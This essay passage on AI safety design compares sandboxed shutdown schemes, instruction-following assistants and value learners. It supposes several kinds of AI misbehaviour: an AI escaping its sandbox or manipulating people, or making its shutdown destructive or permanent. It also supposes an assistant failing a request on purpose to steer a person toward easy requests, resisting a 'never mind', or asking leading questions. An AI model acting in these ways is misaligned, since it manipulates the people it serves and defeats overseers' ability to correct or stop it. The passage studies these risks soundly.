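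The design depends on getting these judgements of difficulty right. If the inner sandbox is too strong, an AI may learn to manipulate people before it can escape. It might also shut itself down destructively, or change the world first to make sure the shutdown lasts. Conitzer also worries that after a shutdown the operators might strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the AI, repeatedly, until the safeguard no longer worked. Or the AI might serve people well for years and escape only after they had come to depend on it.

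### Following instructions instead of learning values

A designer could also have the AI do what people tell it and leave their deeper values alone. Whether this removes the incentive to steer people depends on how the AI scores instructions over time.

Suppose an assistant succeeds at 30 percent of hard requests and 90 percent of easy ones, and a person makes ten requests, of which four in five are normally hard. The assistant can expect to fulfil 4.2 of them. If it can get the person to make only easy requests after the first, it can expect to fulfil about 8.5. Even if it had to fail the first request on purpose to teach the person to ask for less, it could still expect to fulfil 8.1. An assistant that maximises the number of requests it fulfils therefore has the same kind of reason to influence people as the child who could choose which parent to ask.

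An assistant that serves only the present instruction lacks this reason, because the person has already given the instruction and later ones don't affect the score. But some instructions take a long time to carry out, and an assistant told to fetch coffee still has a reason to avoid hearing "never mind", unless it plans as if no such message will come or has a design like Hudson's that makes it accept one.

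Having to interpret requests brings back part of the incentive to influence people. If someone asks for a nice hotel, the assistant may have to ask what they mean. An assistant that scores itself by the clarified request scores higher by asking a leading question, such as whether anywhere near the station would do. To avoid this, it has to treat the answer as evidence of what the person originally meant, which makes it a value learner on a small scale.

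People who favour these designs argue that they leave developers with less to get right. Nayebi sees correction as an alternative to encoding the whole of human morality. Hudson points out that the off-switch result assumes an AI already trying to maximise what the human wants, and that nobody yet knows how to build one reliably. Both arguments are strong for shutdown, where the signal is simple and the agent's response is easy to check.

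Instructions work less well for influence because, as the church example showed, they may not settle whether a suggestion is useful advice or manipulation. The assistant could avoid the question by never trying to change anyone, but some people ask to be changed, as Diana would if she hired the personal trainer. To tell which ways of persuading her are acceptable, the assistant would need to know a good deal about what she values.

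An obedient AI will also obey the wrong person. Hudson warns that whoever controls the channel for updating an AI could switch it from a socially beneficial goal to a private one, and calls for rules about who may use the channel and for what. A value learner that correctly models how orders relate to its owner's values would treat a thief's orders as poor evidence of what its owner wants, while an AI that simply accepts instructions relies on someone else to prevent a thief from instructing it.
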